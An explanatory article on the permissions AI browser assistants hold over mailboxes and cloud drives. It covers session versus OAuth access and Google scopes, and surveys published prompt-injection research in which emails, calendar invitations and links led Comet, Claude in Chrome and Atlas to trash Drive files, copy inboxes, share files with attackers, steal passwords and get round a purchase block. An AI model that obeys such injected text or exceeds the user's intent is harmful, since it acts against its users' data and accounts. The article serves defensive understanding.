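# AI browser assistants with write access to mailboxes and cloud drives: broad permissions and how to narrow them

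## How does a browser assistant get to act on a mailbox or a drive?

A browser assistant is an AI model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. Some assistants are extensions to an ordinary browser, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, and others are part of the browser itself. A browser assistant can archive an email, answer it, or move its attachment to a cloud drive, whereas a plain chatbot can only comment on an email that the user pastes in. To do this, the assistant needs write access, permission to change what is in the account, which in practice often includes sending, sharing and deleting. The damage a mistaken or manipulated assistant can do depends largely on how it got its access and what the access covers.

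Each morning, a browser assistant might label and archive the newsletters in its user's Gmail account, draft replies to two colleagues, and file invoice attachments in one Google Drive folder. It never needs to send or delete a message or share a file for this routine, which is close to what vendors advertise. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* lists cleaning up promotional email and sorting Drive files among its uses, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes browser tasks that run on a daily schedule.

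Suppose the user types "archive my newsletters". The assistant can do this in the Gmail tab where the user is already logged in (session access), or through Google's API with a credential the user granted on a consent screen (token access). The inbox looks the same either way, but the limits on the assistant are quite different.

### Session access: the logged-in tab

When a person logs in to Gmail, Google's server sends the browser a cookie, a string of data that the browser attaches to every later request to the site. The server checks the cookie, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. Anything that can make that browser send requests to Gmail can therefore act as the user.

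To carry out the request to archive newsletters, the extension reads the text of the Gmail tab, takes a screenshot, and passes both to the model. The model picks out a message that looks like a newsletter and returns an action, such as clicking the checkbox beside it. The extension performs the click, the model gets a new view of the page, and the cycle repeats until only the Archive button is left to click. The user doesn't have to explain to the model that this button takes mail out of the inbox, according to Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, a help page from the product's beta period. When the extension clicks the button, Gmail's page code sends a request to Google, the browser attaches the cookie, and Google's server archives the messages.

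The same chain would work for actions other than archiving. The Delete button is in the same toolbar, and a click on it would send the same cookie. A Google web session also extends to the other Google sites that the person uses while signed in, so the assistant could easily get from the tab with the newsletters to the sharing menu of every file in the user's Drive.

This route is attractive because it works almost everywhere. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the examples of internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, which have no other link to an assistant, and says the extension acts on them "using your existing logins". The user doesn't have to set up each site and sees no consent screen from Google.

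The assistant may therefore be able to do more than the user asks. Anthropic's help page offers a sample instruction for drafting replies in bulk that includes the words "Don't send, just stage them for my review." This instruction is sensible, but the Send button is still on the page, and the cookie would authorize a click on it. Anthropic also offers a sign-in through the password manager 1Password in which the model never sees the password. This protects the password but doesn't restrict the assistant, which no longer needs the password once the session is open.

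### Token access: the consent screen and the connector

Token access uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained access to everything the password protected. The user could not limit that access to part of the data or to a period of time. To cut off one application, the user had to change the password, which cut off all the others as well.

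OAuth gives each application its own credential, an access token, which Hardt defines as "a string denoting a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail or changing files.

The developer first registers the example assistant with Google and receives a client ID that identifies the application. For its Workspace connectors, Google also requires the developer to mark an ordinary user-facing client as one for an AI-powered agent. When the user connects Gmail, the assistant sends the browser to a Google page whose address includes the scopes the assistant is requesting. The user logs in with Google, not with the assistant, and sees a consent screen that lists the permissions. If the user agrees, Google returns a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. The user may grant only some of the permissions, so Google also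 returns a list of the granted scopes and advises developers to switch off any feature whose scope was not granted.

The assistant then attaches the access token to each request, much as the browser attaches the cookie. But with a token, Google's server checks each request against the token's scopes and refuses any that fall outside them.

Access tokens are short-lived. With only an access token, a user of Google's connectors would have to sign in again about every hour, so an assistant couldn't run each morning on its own. The assistant therefore uses a second credential, called a refresh token, which it sends only to Google's authorization server in exchange for a new access token. Google issues a refresh token only if the assistant asks for offline access when it first requests permission. A stolen access token works for about an hour, but the assistant's own access can last for months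 because the refresh token keeps renewing it. The user has in effect granted a standing permission, which stays valid between tasks until someone revokes it.

Refresh tokens sometimes stop working on their own. Google allows 100 for each combination of account and client ID, and issuing another invalidates the oldest without warning. If a project is in "Testing" status and open to users outside the developer's organization, its refresh tokens expire after seven days, unless it requests little more than a name and an email address. Someone who builds a private Gmail connector this way can expect to sign in once a week.

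An assistant usually reaches the programming interface through a connector, software that links it to a service and gives it a fixed list of tools. Many connectors are MCP servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving AI models tools. Anthropic developed the standard, according to the trade publication Techzine. On 1 May 2026 Google opened its own MCP servers for Workspace, its suite of office applications, to developers as a public preview. Each Workspace product has a separate server, so the example assistant needs one connection for Gmail and another for Drive.

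Google's *MCP Reference* lists the tools for Gmail, which search and read threads, create and list drafts, and add or remove labels. None is called "archive". Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, explains that Gmail has no separate archive flag; a message is in the archive when it lacks the INBOX label. To archive the newsletters, the model therefore calls the search tool, picks the threads that look like newsletters, and calls unlabel_thread for each one with the thread's identifier and the label INBOX. The header of the call contains the access token, which Google's server checks before removing the label.

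At this point the scope can stop the assistant. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, unlabel_thread requires a scope that permits changes to mail, but the scopes in Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* cover only reading and composing. Going by these documents, an assistant with only the setup guide's scopes could draft the replies to the two colleagues but could not archive any newsletters. No wording in an email or a prompt would change that, because Google's server, not the model, blocks the request.

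The list of tools is a weaker limit because it does not restrict the token. Google's list has no tool for sending mail, so a model that works only through this connector cannot send any. But other code in the same application, or a thief with a copy of the token, could use it with Gmail's ordinary API to do whatever the scopes permit. The list also has no "delete" tool, but Google documents TRASH as one of the system labels for use with the labelling tools, so the model may still be able to move mail to the trash.

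### What differs between the routes

| | Session access | Token access |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the assistant | The user's own rights on the site, and any limits in the browser or the assistant | The granted scopes, within the user's own rights; the connector's tools |
| How long access lasts | Until the user signs out or the session ends | About an hour per access token; a refresh token extends this until it expires or the user revokes it |
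| What the provider can see | Requests that carry the user's login | Requests that carry the assistant's client ID and scopes |
| How to revoke it | Sign out, or remove the extension | Remove the application's access in the account settings |

**An OAuth scope does not limit an assistant that works through the logged-in tab.** Google checks scopes on requests that carry a token, but a click in the tab sends a request with the user's login cookie, which has no scope to check. Suppose the user connects Gmail with read-only permission and also installs the extension. The assistant cannot archive anything through the connector, but it can archive, delete, forward and send messages through the tab. Anthropic's side panel offers both the user's connectors and control of the open page in the same session. A user who has picked the narrowest scope may believe that the assistant is read-only, although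 the scope restricts only the connector.

Session access is similar in breadth to the password sharing that OAuth was meant to end. The assistant can use everything the password gives access to, although it does not hold the password itself.

The duration of access is harder to compare. For work accounts, Google sets web sessions to 14 days by default, after which the user must sign in again. A refresh token may well last longer. Signing out ends the user's own session along with the assistant's, and few people sign out of their email every evening. Removing the extension is more practical because it leaves the user logged in. With token access, the user can revoke one application's access at any time, according to the developer guide *Refresh Tokens*, and the application must then ask for consent again. The password and all other applications are unaffected.

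What the provider can see matters when someone has to work out what went wrong. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence "the unit of accountability". With token access, the assistant has its own identity alongside the user's, and the administrator of a work account can review its OAuth events in Google's logs. With session access, the cookie identifies only one principal, the user. Google may be able to guess at automation from the speed or pattern of the clicks, but the cookie does not show whether a person or a model chose them.

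### Whose instructions, whose authority

A cookie or token shows that a request has the user's authority, but not that the user wanted it. This matters because an assistant asked to sort newsletters has to read them, and its language model receives their text and the user's request as a single sequence of text, so it may mistake instructions in a newsletter for the user's own.

Prompt injection is text in an email, file or page that the model follows as if the user had written it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for draft replies, and a hidden instruction in one message could lead the model to forward the user's other emails to an attacker. Google warns that such instructions can let an attacker change, steal or delete the user's data, and advises people not to have the assistant process email from unverified sources. That advice is sound but hard to follow if the assistant sorts incoming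 mail, because it then reads whatever strangers send.

An assistant that obeys such a message is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether to use the user's authority or its own for each file.

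*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security vendor Semgrep, applies Hardy's story to AI agents on the web, and the parallel with a browser assistant is close. The sender of a newsletter has no right to open the user's mailbox, but the assistant does, and it receives the sender's words along with the user's. If anything, the assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler, because the Tymshare user could supply only a file name, while the sender of an email can supply a whole plan of action.

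Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies one object and authorizes its use, so the compiler would have received a particular file's identity together with the right to write to it. An OAuth token authorizes a class of operations but does not identify a specific object. The model then chooses the thread, recipient or file, possibly influenced by a stranger's email.

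The older principle of least privilege limits the damage a mistake can do. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The example assistant would need permission only to label and archive newsletters, write drafts to two addresses, read the messages these jobs involve, and add files to one folder. Session access is not limited to these jobs. Token access comes closer, but the scope that lets the assistant archive a newsletter also applies to every other message in the mailbox.

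## Why do these assistants end up with broad, standing permissions?

Google has no permission that covers only the example assistant's morning routine. A developer has to choose from a fixed set of scopes, and any choice that covers the routine also lets the assistant send mail to anyone and move any message to the trash. Part of this excess comes from how Google divides the scopes. The rest comes from developers, who often have practical reasons to ask for more than the task requires, and from permissions that last longer than the task.

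### What the scopes permit

Google sorts scopes into three classes. Non-sensitive scopes give the least access and require only a basic check of the application. Sensitive scopes require additional verification, and restricted scopes, which give wide access to a user's data, require the most. The table combines Google's developer pages with *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, its guide for developers whose applications are under review.

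| Scope | What the application can do | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.labels | Create, rename and delete labels, but not put them on messages | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text or attachments | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Read all messages, attachments and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send mail, but not read any | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Read, write and delete drafts, and send mail | Restricted |
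| gmail.modify | Read all mail, change its labels, write drafts, send, and move messages to the trash | Restricted |
| Full Gmail access | All of the above, and delete messages permanently | Restricted |
| drive.file | See, change, create and delete only the files used with this application | Non-sensitive |
| drive.readonly | See and download every file | Restricted |
| drive | See, change, create, delete and share every file | Restricted |

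Scope names can mislead. Despite its name, gmail.labels covers only the list of labels, not their use on messages. It can also do more harm than its class suggests. According to Google's *gmail v1*, a machine-readable description of the Gmail interface, deleting a label is immediate and permanent and removes it from every message that had it. An assistant with this scope could therefore undo years of filing, even though it couldn't read any email.

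The classes reflect how much of the user's data an application can reach, which isn't the same as how much harm it can do. gmail.send is in a lower class than gmail.metadata, even though it lets an application email the user's employer in the user's name, while gmail.metadata doesn't let it change anything.

An assistant that connects to Gmail through IMAP and SMTP, the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use, has to request full access because no narrower scope works with them. Full access lets the assistant delete messages permanently, whether or not it needs to. Google tells developers to request this scope only if they need permanent deletion, and tells those using IMAP and SMTP to switch to the Gmail API and request less.

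Microsoft divides the permissions differently in Microsoft Graph, its programming interface for Outlook mail, OneDrive files and other services. Mail.ReadBasic roughly corresponds to gmail.metadata, and Mail.Read to gmail.readonly. Mail.ReadWrite lets an application create, change and delete mail, including drafts, but sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. An Outlook version of the example assistant could therefore archive newsletters and write drafts without being able to send anything, though it could still delete mail. Files.Read and Files.ReadWrite apply to the user's whole OneDrive, while Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder applies only to the application's own folder.

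### The example assistant, task by task

**Labelling and archiving.** Developers often say, correctly, that an application needs gmail.modify just to label a message. Google's reference page for changing a message's labels, *Method: users.messages.modify*, lists three acceptable scopes: full access, gmail.modify, and a variant of gmail.modify for administrators acting on behalf of users in their organization. Of these, gmail.modify is the narrowest available to an ordinary user's assistant. Archiving needs the same scope because it also changes a message's labels. *Archive, unarchive, mark read or unread, star or change Gmail message labels*, from the software company OpenWork Labs, reaches the same conclusion for the company's own connector and specifically rules out gmail.labels and gmail.compose.

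Google's machine-readable description lists the scopes accepted for each method, so it also shows what else gmail.modify allows. The assistant can read every message and download every attachment. It can send new messages and existing drafts, move messages to the trash and back, and delete drafts permanently. It can also insert a message that nobody sent into the mailbox, bypassing most of the scanning that Gmail applies to incoming mail. It can't permanently delete messages other than drafts, set up automatic forwarding or switch on the vacation responder.

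In the same document, Google describes gmail.modify as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account", without mentioning labels, archiving or the trash. A user who wants only a tidier inbox has to agree to a permission described this way.

To draft replies in Gmail, an assistant needs one of four scopes: gmail.compose, gmail.modify, full access, or a special scope for Gmail add-ons, which are small applications that run inside Gmail. Google accepts the same four scopes for sending a draft, so no scope lets an assistant write drafts without also letting it send them. If a developer promises that the assistant "only drafts", that describes how the software behaves, not what its permission allows.

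To draft a reply to the colleague's message, the assistant would need gmail.readonly as well as gmail.compose, because gmail.compose alone wouldn't let it read the message. Google uses this pair for the "Draft a reply" step in Workspace Studio, its product for building automated workflows. The example assistant already has gmail.modify for the newsletters, so it needs no additional scope for drafting. No Gmail scope can restrict the replies to two addresses.

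To file invoices, the assistant has to download attachments, which requires gmail.readonly or a broader scope. It already has this access. For the Drive folder, drive.file should be enough, because it covers files and folders that the user opens or creates with the application. The assistant can create the invoice folder itself, or the user can select files in the Google Picker, a window for choosing items from Drive. According to the review guide, applications that only upload, download or delete specific files, or create folders, should not request a broader scope.

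The whole routine therefore needs gmail.modify and drive.file. The Drive permission is close to the task, but the Gmail permission is much broader.

In practice, the Drive permission is often broad too. The "Save attachments" step in Workspace Studio does nearly what the example assistant does with invoices, and its scopes include full access to Drive as well as drive.file. Google says that Studio uses "only the minimum permissions required to perform each individual action", but it doesn't explain why this step needs full access. Perhaps the step has to work with any folder the user already has.

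Google's sample code may also contribute. A sample in Google's guide to creating and filling Drive folders requests full access to Drive just to create a folder named "Invoices". The sample in Google's *create file* documentation requests the same scope to create a single file. Both would presumably work with the narrower drive.file scope. A developer who copies either sample without changing the scope gets an application that can delete or share everything in the user's Drive.

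### Why developers ask for more, and for longer

A scope specifies a kind of operation but not its purpose. No Gmail scope distinguishes archiving a newsletter from archiving a tax notice. Developers tell users the purpose separately, and Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires them to use data only as they describe in the application and its privacy policy. This rule gives Google grounds to act against a developer who breaks it, but it does not block requests, and an assistant may archive the wrong message even when its developer has been honest.

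**Unattended work needs a permission that is always on.** Some Gmail permissions work only while the user is present. For example, the add-on scope for drafts, which Google puts in the lowest class, applies only "when you interact with the add-on". The example assistant runs in the morning whether or not anyone is at the keyboard, so it needs the ordinary scopes and a refresh token.

Watching for new mail also requires broad, standing permissions. An application can subscribe to notifications about a mailbox if it has gmail.metadata, gmail.readonly, gmail.modify or full access. Each of these covers at least the headers of every message in the mailbox, and none is limited to certain hours. Workspace Studio asks for authorization once and then runs in the background, even when the user isn't signed in.

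Developers don't always have to ask for standing access. According to Google, web applications get short-term access unless they request offline access, but desktop applications do not have the same default. A desktop assistant may therefore have a standing permission that nobody specifically chose.

**The assistant's tasks aren't known when the user grants permission.** The developer of an invoicing program knows its features in advance, but a general assistant might be asked to find a contract, rename fifty files or summarize a folder of meeting notes. Neither its developer nor the user can predict these requests when Google asks for consent, so the easy solution is to request a scope that covers anything the user might want.

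Workspace Studio shows the difference within one product. Its "Add or remove labels" step requires two Gmail scopes and nothing from Drive. Its AI steps, which include "Ask Gemini", "Summarize", "Decide" and even "Recap unread emails", all require the same permissions: full access to Drive, access to Docs and Sheets, and permission to search across the user's Google data. A plausible explanation is that a prompt can refer to any document, so Google gives the step access to all of them.

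Procesio, which sells an automation platform, gives a similar reason for requesting full access to Drive. In *Google OAuth Scopes*, it cites features the platform "might provide", such as creating, deleting and organizing files. It adds that users can add or remove scopes to suit each automation, which helps users who know which scopes they need.

**Asking once is easier than asking again.** Cronofy, a company that connects calendars, asks all its users for access to Drive so that it can attach files to calendar events. According to Cronofy's *Why do you need access to my Google Drive?*, the company looked for a way to let users opt in, but decided to ask everyone because every opt-in option required more than one application and more powerful scopes. The scope it requests is drive.file, so little harm is likely, but the same reasoning applies equally to a broader scope.

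If an application requests too few permissions, some features fail as soon as users try them. In *Insufficient Integration permissions to set Gmail labels*, a thread on the forum of the automation tool Activepieces, a user found that the tool could not set labels because it requested neither gmail.modify nor full access. The user tried to add the missing permission through a private Google project, but the tool kept requesting the same scopes. Developers hear about this kind of failure within days, whereas users rarely complain about a permission that an application holds and never uses.

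Google's review process also encourages broad permissions. If a developer starts using a new scope before Google has approved it, users see a warning that the application is unverified. Choosing a narrower scope may not save work either. Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference* says that gmail.compose triggers the same security assessment as gmail.readonly and gmail.modify. If an assistant needs to read mail, its developer therefore gains little at review by leaving out permission to change it.

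Developers also have some incentive to request narrower permissions. Google tells them that users are more willing to grant limited, clearly described scopes. This probably matters most for applications that people are only trying out. Someone who has already decided to have an assistant sort their mail may well accept whatever permissions are on the consent screen.

**New features can use an old grant.** Suppose the user connected the example assistant when it could only write drafts, and the developer requested gmail.compose and gmail.readonly. A year later, the developer adds a feature that sends replies automatically. The gmail.compose scope already allows sending, so the old token works and Google has no reason to show a new consent screen. The user agreed to that scope, but at a time when the assistant couldn't send email.

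Some connectors have gained new abilities over time. Google's newer setup guide for its Gmail MCP server adds gmail.modify to the scopes for reading and composing, and the server now has tools for sending, forwarding and trashing mail. Claude's Gmail connector can now send mail too.

Old grants can also remain in force after a developer decides to ask for less. Google advises developers who switch to a narrower scope to revoke each user's existing token and ask for consent again, because only a new grant produces a refresh token without the old scope. If the developer revokes tokens before users return to the application, anything that runs in the background, such as an assistant's morning routine, stops working until they return, which will probably annoy some customers. Google says it will revoke tokens that contain unapproved restricted scopes, so a broad grant that Google never approved,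 or no longer approves, should eventually end, but an approved one can continue.

### What Google's review checks

A developer who wants a restricted scope for a public application must list it in Google's console and explain why the application needs it. Google's reviewers compare this list with the scopes on the consent screen and reject scopes for features that don't exist yet. If they recommend a narrower scope, the developer either agrees to switch or explains why it won't work. For an exception on Drive, Google asks for evidence that the application would lose functionality.

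In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a discussion on the forum of the file-copying tool rclone, a developer says that Google's reviewers did not consider access to existing files a sufficient reason for the full Drive scope, since the user could select those files and share them with the application under drive.file. Another participant asks how a user was supposed to do that, which is a fair question because people use rclone to copy entire drives.

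Restricted scopes can also require a security assessment. The reviewers tell developers in a standard message, reposted in a public group as *Private message regarding*, that every application requesting restricted access must complete a third-party assessment under a scheme called CASA. Google's developer page mentions only applications that store restricted data on servers or transmit it. An assistant that sends the user's email to a model on its vendor's servers seems to fall under either version.

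The example assistant could pass this review honestly and still have far more access than it needs. The reviewers ask whether a real feature requires the scope. Labelling is a real feature, and gmail.modify is the narrowest scope that allows it, so the developer can justify the request. Approval also lets the assistant send and trash mail, because the same scope covers those actions.

Their guide isn't much help here. It suggests replacing gmail.modify with gmail.send and gmail.labels, but that combination can't label a message. It also recommends gmail.modify for applications that only create labels and don't mark messages, which looks like a mistake, since gmail.labels is enough to create labels.

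The rule against requesting scopes for future features also restricts a general assistant less than an ordinary application. If the feature is "do what the user asks with their files", it exists from the first day, and almost any Drive scope supports it. The review covers the application as a whole, so someone who uses the assistant only for newsletters grants the same gmail.modify scope as someone who has it manage all their email.

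The security assessment concerns how well a developer protects stored email and tokens. Even if that protection is very good, the assistant may misread an instruction and use a valid token to send the wrong message.

Some assistants skip review because Google offers a quick setup, with no verification, for people who want to connect an AI application to their own account. This is reasonable, since only their own mail is at risk. But they have to judge the scopes alone, and the list in the Gmail setup guide includes gmail.modify.

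Google's review guide doesn't report how often reviewers recommend a narrower scope or how often developers say they can't use one. It therefore can't be used to estimate what share of approved mail and Drive applications have more access than they use.

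## What can an attacker do by sending an email or a calendar invitation?

Anyone who knows a person's address can put text into their mailbox or calendar, and an assistant that handles either will read it. In demonstrations, security researchers have used this to make browser assistants move Drive files to the trash, share a whole Drive with an outsider, copy an inbox and take over other accounts. They report no attack on a real user. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so their original reports, read alongside the assistant vendors' responses, are better evidence than the headlines.

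### The Comet Drive wiper

Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, reported the most plainly destructive attack. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a test of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet's connectors to Gmail and Google Drive let it read email, browse folders, and move, rename or delete files.

The user asked Comet to check the mailbox and complete all recent organization tasks, a vague but harmless request. The attacker had sent an email with instructions to delete certain types of files and any files that weren't in a folder. It looked like a colleague's note about tidying the Drive. Comet treated the note as one of the user's tasks and moved the files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

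Straiker calls this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click a link or open the email. The user still has to make a request that leads the assistant to the message. With the example assistant, an attacker wouldn't have to wait for such a request, because the assistant is scheduled to read new mail every morning.

Some press accounts overstated the damage. The Hacker News described an attack that could wipe the entire contents of a user's Drive, and SC Media's *Novel Comet-targeted attack wipes Google Drive* said they could be "completely erased". Rousseau's evidence is a screenshot of deleted files in Drive's trash, and their owner can restore them while they are still there. Rousseau recommends requiring confirmation before an agent empties the trash, but doesn't report that Comet emptied it. The report is easy to misread because it calls the attack a wiper and compares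 it to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which malware permanently deleted data. Rousseau also warns that such instructions could spread through shared folders and team drives, but describes no test of this.

The attack fits the definition of prompt injection, and Rousseau calls it that, although The Hacker News also wrote that it didn't rely on prompt injection. The user had asked Comet to carry out tasks it found in email, so Comet was supposed to follow instructions in messages. The user presumably meant tasks from real colleagues, but Comet didn't check whether this one came from a colleague. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would have trouble catching such an email, because a real colleague might write the same thing.

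Rousseau attributes part of the success to the email's polite tone and orderly list of steps. That may be right, but the report doesn't give the number of runs or the success rates with and without the polite wording. The academic study it cites measured how politeness affected ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and Rousseau acknowledges that the study didn't address agents.

**The wiper needed permission to change existing files across the Drive.** Rousseau doesn't name the scope, but Google's full drive scope would allow everything Comet did. Comet couldn't have trashed anything with only drive.readonly, and with drive.file it could have trashed only files the user had opened or created with Comet. For the example assistant, those files would be the invoices. Rousseau doesn't include a response from Perplexity or say whether the company changed anything.

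Two earlier reports are easy to confuse with this one. In August 2025, Straiker described an email that led an agent to leak files from Drive, which doesn't require permission to change them. In October 2025, the security company LayerX described CometJacking, an attack in which clicking a link gave Comet instructions to collect data from connected services such as Gmail and send it to the attacker. That attack needed read access to those services. According to the newsletter aicentral, Perplexity at first classified what appears to be LayerX's report as having no security impact.

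### A calendar invitation to Comet

In March 2026, Zenity (2026), another company that sells security for AI agents, announced a family of attacks it named PleaseFix. In the Comet version, the attacker sends the user an ordinary-looking meeting invitation with instructions further down in the description. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, Comet follows the instructions to a website the attacker controls, where it finds more instructions.

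Zenity Labs' report *PerplexedBrowser* describes how this led Comet to search the user's computer for a file of credentials, open it and send its contents to the researchers. In one version, Comet displayed a warning only after the data had left the computer. In another, it ran in the background and gave no warning. The researchers call the underlying failure "intent collision", meaning that the agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan.

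The same kind of invitation gave the researchers access to passwords in 1Password, a password manager that works with Comet. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the 1Password extension stays unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signs the user in to the web version of the vault. Comet could therefore open the vault and reveal the stored passwords. In a more serious version of the attack, Comet changed the account password and gave the researchers the details they needed to take over the account. Multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

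Narrowing Comet's permission to change the calendar would not have prevented either theft, because the invitation only supplied the instructions and Comet used other access to carry them out. Stealing local files required a browser that would open them for the assistant, and stealing passwords required an unlocked vault.

Zenity Labs reported the local-file attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, rated it critical and changed Comet's code to block the assistant from opening local files. On 13 February 2026, Zenity Labs confirmed that the fix worked. Zenity's March announcement said that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem, but *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later Zenity overview, describes two ways around the block and concludes that each fix closed only the route the researchers had disclosed. The Decoder reports that Perplexity issued a second fix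 in February after the first workaround. Zenity says it disclosed the further bypasses to Perplexity but does not say whether the company has closed all of them.

Even so, a block in the browser's code is stronger than an instruction to the model, because it applies regardless of what the model has read. But the block covers only one kind of access, so an assistant that can't open local files may still follow a stranger's instructions in the user's mailbox.

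1Password said that the root cause lay in Perplexity's browser. In its advisory, 1Password says that it added a setting to turn off automatic sign-in to the web vault, and that users can require confirmation before the extension fills in sensitive data. According to The Decoder, users have to turn these protections on themselves, so people who keep the default settings remain exposed.

### One email to Claude in Chrome

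At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The attack on Claude in Chrome is the most relevant to mail and cloud drives because one email was enough to reach both.

According to Zenity Labs' report on Claude in Chrome, a user asked Claude to summarize recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. The instructions led Claude to use a browser tool to run the researchers' code in an open web page. The code ran with the user's session access and copied the inbox to the researchers' server while Claude produced the summary as usual.

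The researchers also used the user's Drive session to give their own account permission to edit every file. This is harder to undo than the Comet attack. Changing the password or ending all sessions doesn't help, because Google attaches the sharing permission to the files and the attacker uses a separate account. The user has to notice the sharing and remove it from each file. Even then, the attacker keeps any copies they have already downloaded.

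The mailbox also gave the researchers a way into other accounts. They requested sign-in codes or password resets for the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, and the code in the user's browser retrieved the resulting emails. The Claude account was especially useful because it gave them access to the user's connectors, which could include Gmail and Drive. An attack that began in a browser tab could therefore also give the attacker token access, which would continue after the user closed the tab.

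Each of these results depended on different access. Copying the inbox and intercepting the codes required permission to read mail and a way to send data out. Sharing the files required a signed-in Drive session with the right to change sharing settings. An assistant with only a Gmail token and no control of the browser could not have shared anything in Drive.

Zenity's overview advertises attacks with "zero human intervention" and says this one worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. According to the original report, however, the attack could reach Drive in that mode only if the user approved a plan that included the Drive website. The plan looked reasonable for the task, and the user had no reason to think that approving it would lead to sharing every file.

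Zenity Labs sent two reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic closed the first as "Informative", a category for useful reports that don't call for an immediate fix. HackerOne closed the second as a duplicate, and Anthropic said the report wasn't eligible for its disclosure program. Neither decision means the attack failed. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August 2026 that the findings remained unpatched.

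### The other browsers and the vendors' answers

Zenity's other results mostly concern accounts and programs outside mail and cloud storage, but they show what else an assistant in a logged-in browser can reach. Some of the attacks began with a web page, a link or a false entry in the browser's history, not an email.

| Browser | What Zenity reached | Access the harm required |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts; an Amazon order to the attacker's address; the attacker's access to a private GitHub repository | Logged-in sessions with the right to send, buy and invite |
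| Gemini in Chrome | Deletion of live servers in an Amazon cloud account; control of the user's computer | A cloud session with the right to delete; access to a programming tool on the computer |
| Copilot in Edge | The user's browsing history; corruption of a database | Access to the history; access to a database tool on the computer |
| Comet | Control of the user's computer | Access to AI software running on the computer |

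The Amazon order shows how blocking one particular action can fail. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from making the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched, but an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* said the company had updated Atlas earlier in the year to address the issue. OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on 9 August 2026 and said the protections also covered browsing in the new ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be partly right, since an update can make a particular attack harder without removing its cause. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI expected some attacks of this kind to persist.

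Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors issued fixes while others argued that the behaviour was intended. In a separate case, Cato Networks, a security company, hid instructions in the final part of a web address. Google classified the problem as low-severity intended behaviour, according to The Hacker News, while Perplexity and Microsoft released patches. The absence of a fix may therefore mean that a vendor doesn't consider the behaviour a security flaw, rather than that it couldn't reproduce the attack.

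Zenity presented demonstrations at Black Hat, and a demonstration that copies a test inbox doesn't harm anyone's privacy. However, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), says the flaws caused "significant harm" to users' privacy and property. The monitor states that its entries don't represent the OECD's official views.

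Zenity announced $125 million in funding in the week of the conference, so it had a commercial interest in dramatic results. But Perplexity reproduced the local-file attack itself, and researchers at the University of Washington, who had no security product to sell, found related weaknesses. They got Atlas to let one website steal information from another and found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini, Claude and Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. The commercial interest matters more in what the companies leave out. Straiker and Zenity describe their successes in detail but don't publish how many attempts failed, so readers can't tell from their reports how likely an attack is to work.

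### Why a low success rate still matters

Estimating how often attacks work requires running many of them under the same conditions and counting the successes. Anthropic reported that new safeguards reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% in its August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, an invite-only preview (Willison, 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*). *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, September 2026) still presented these figures as if they described the current extension. They are better read as historical, because the product and the models behind it have changed since the pilot.

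Borah, who works for the security company Akto, also applies the 11% to "thousands of daily sessions", but the figure is the share of injection attacks that succeed, not the share of sessions that go wrong. It doesn't apply when an assistant reads a hundred genuine newsletters. A user's risk depends on both the success rate and how many hostile messages arrive.

An attack success rate that looks small in a test can matter for an assistant that reads every incoming message, because the chance that at least one attack works grows with the number of attacks. If each hostile message independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. As an invented example, suppose an assistant reads 50 emails a day, or about 18,000 a year, and one in a thousand is hostile. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of those roughly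 18 attacks works is about 17%. With 100 attacks, it would be about 63%.

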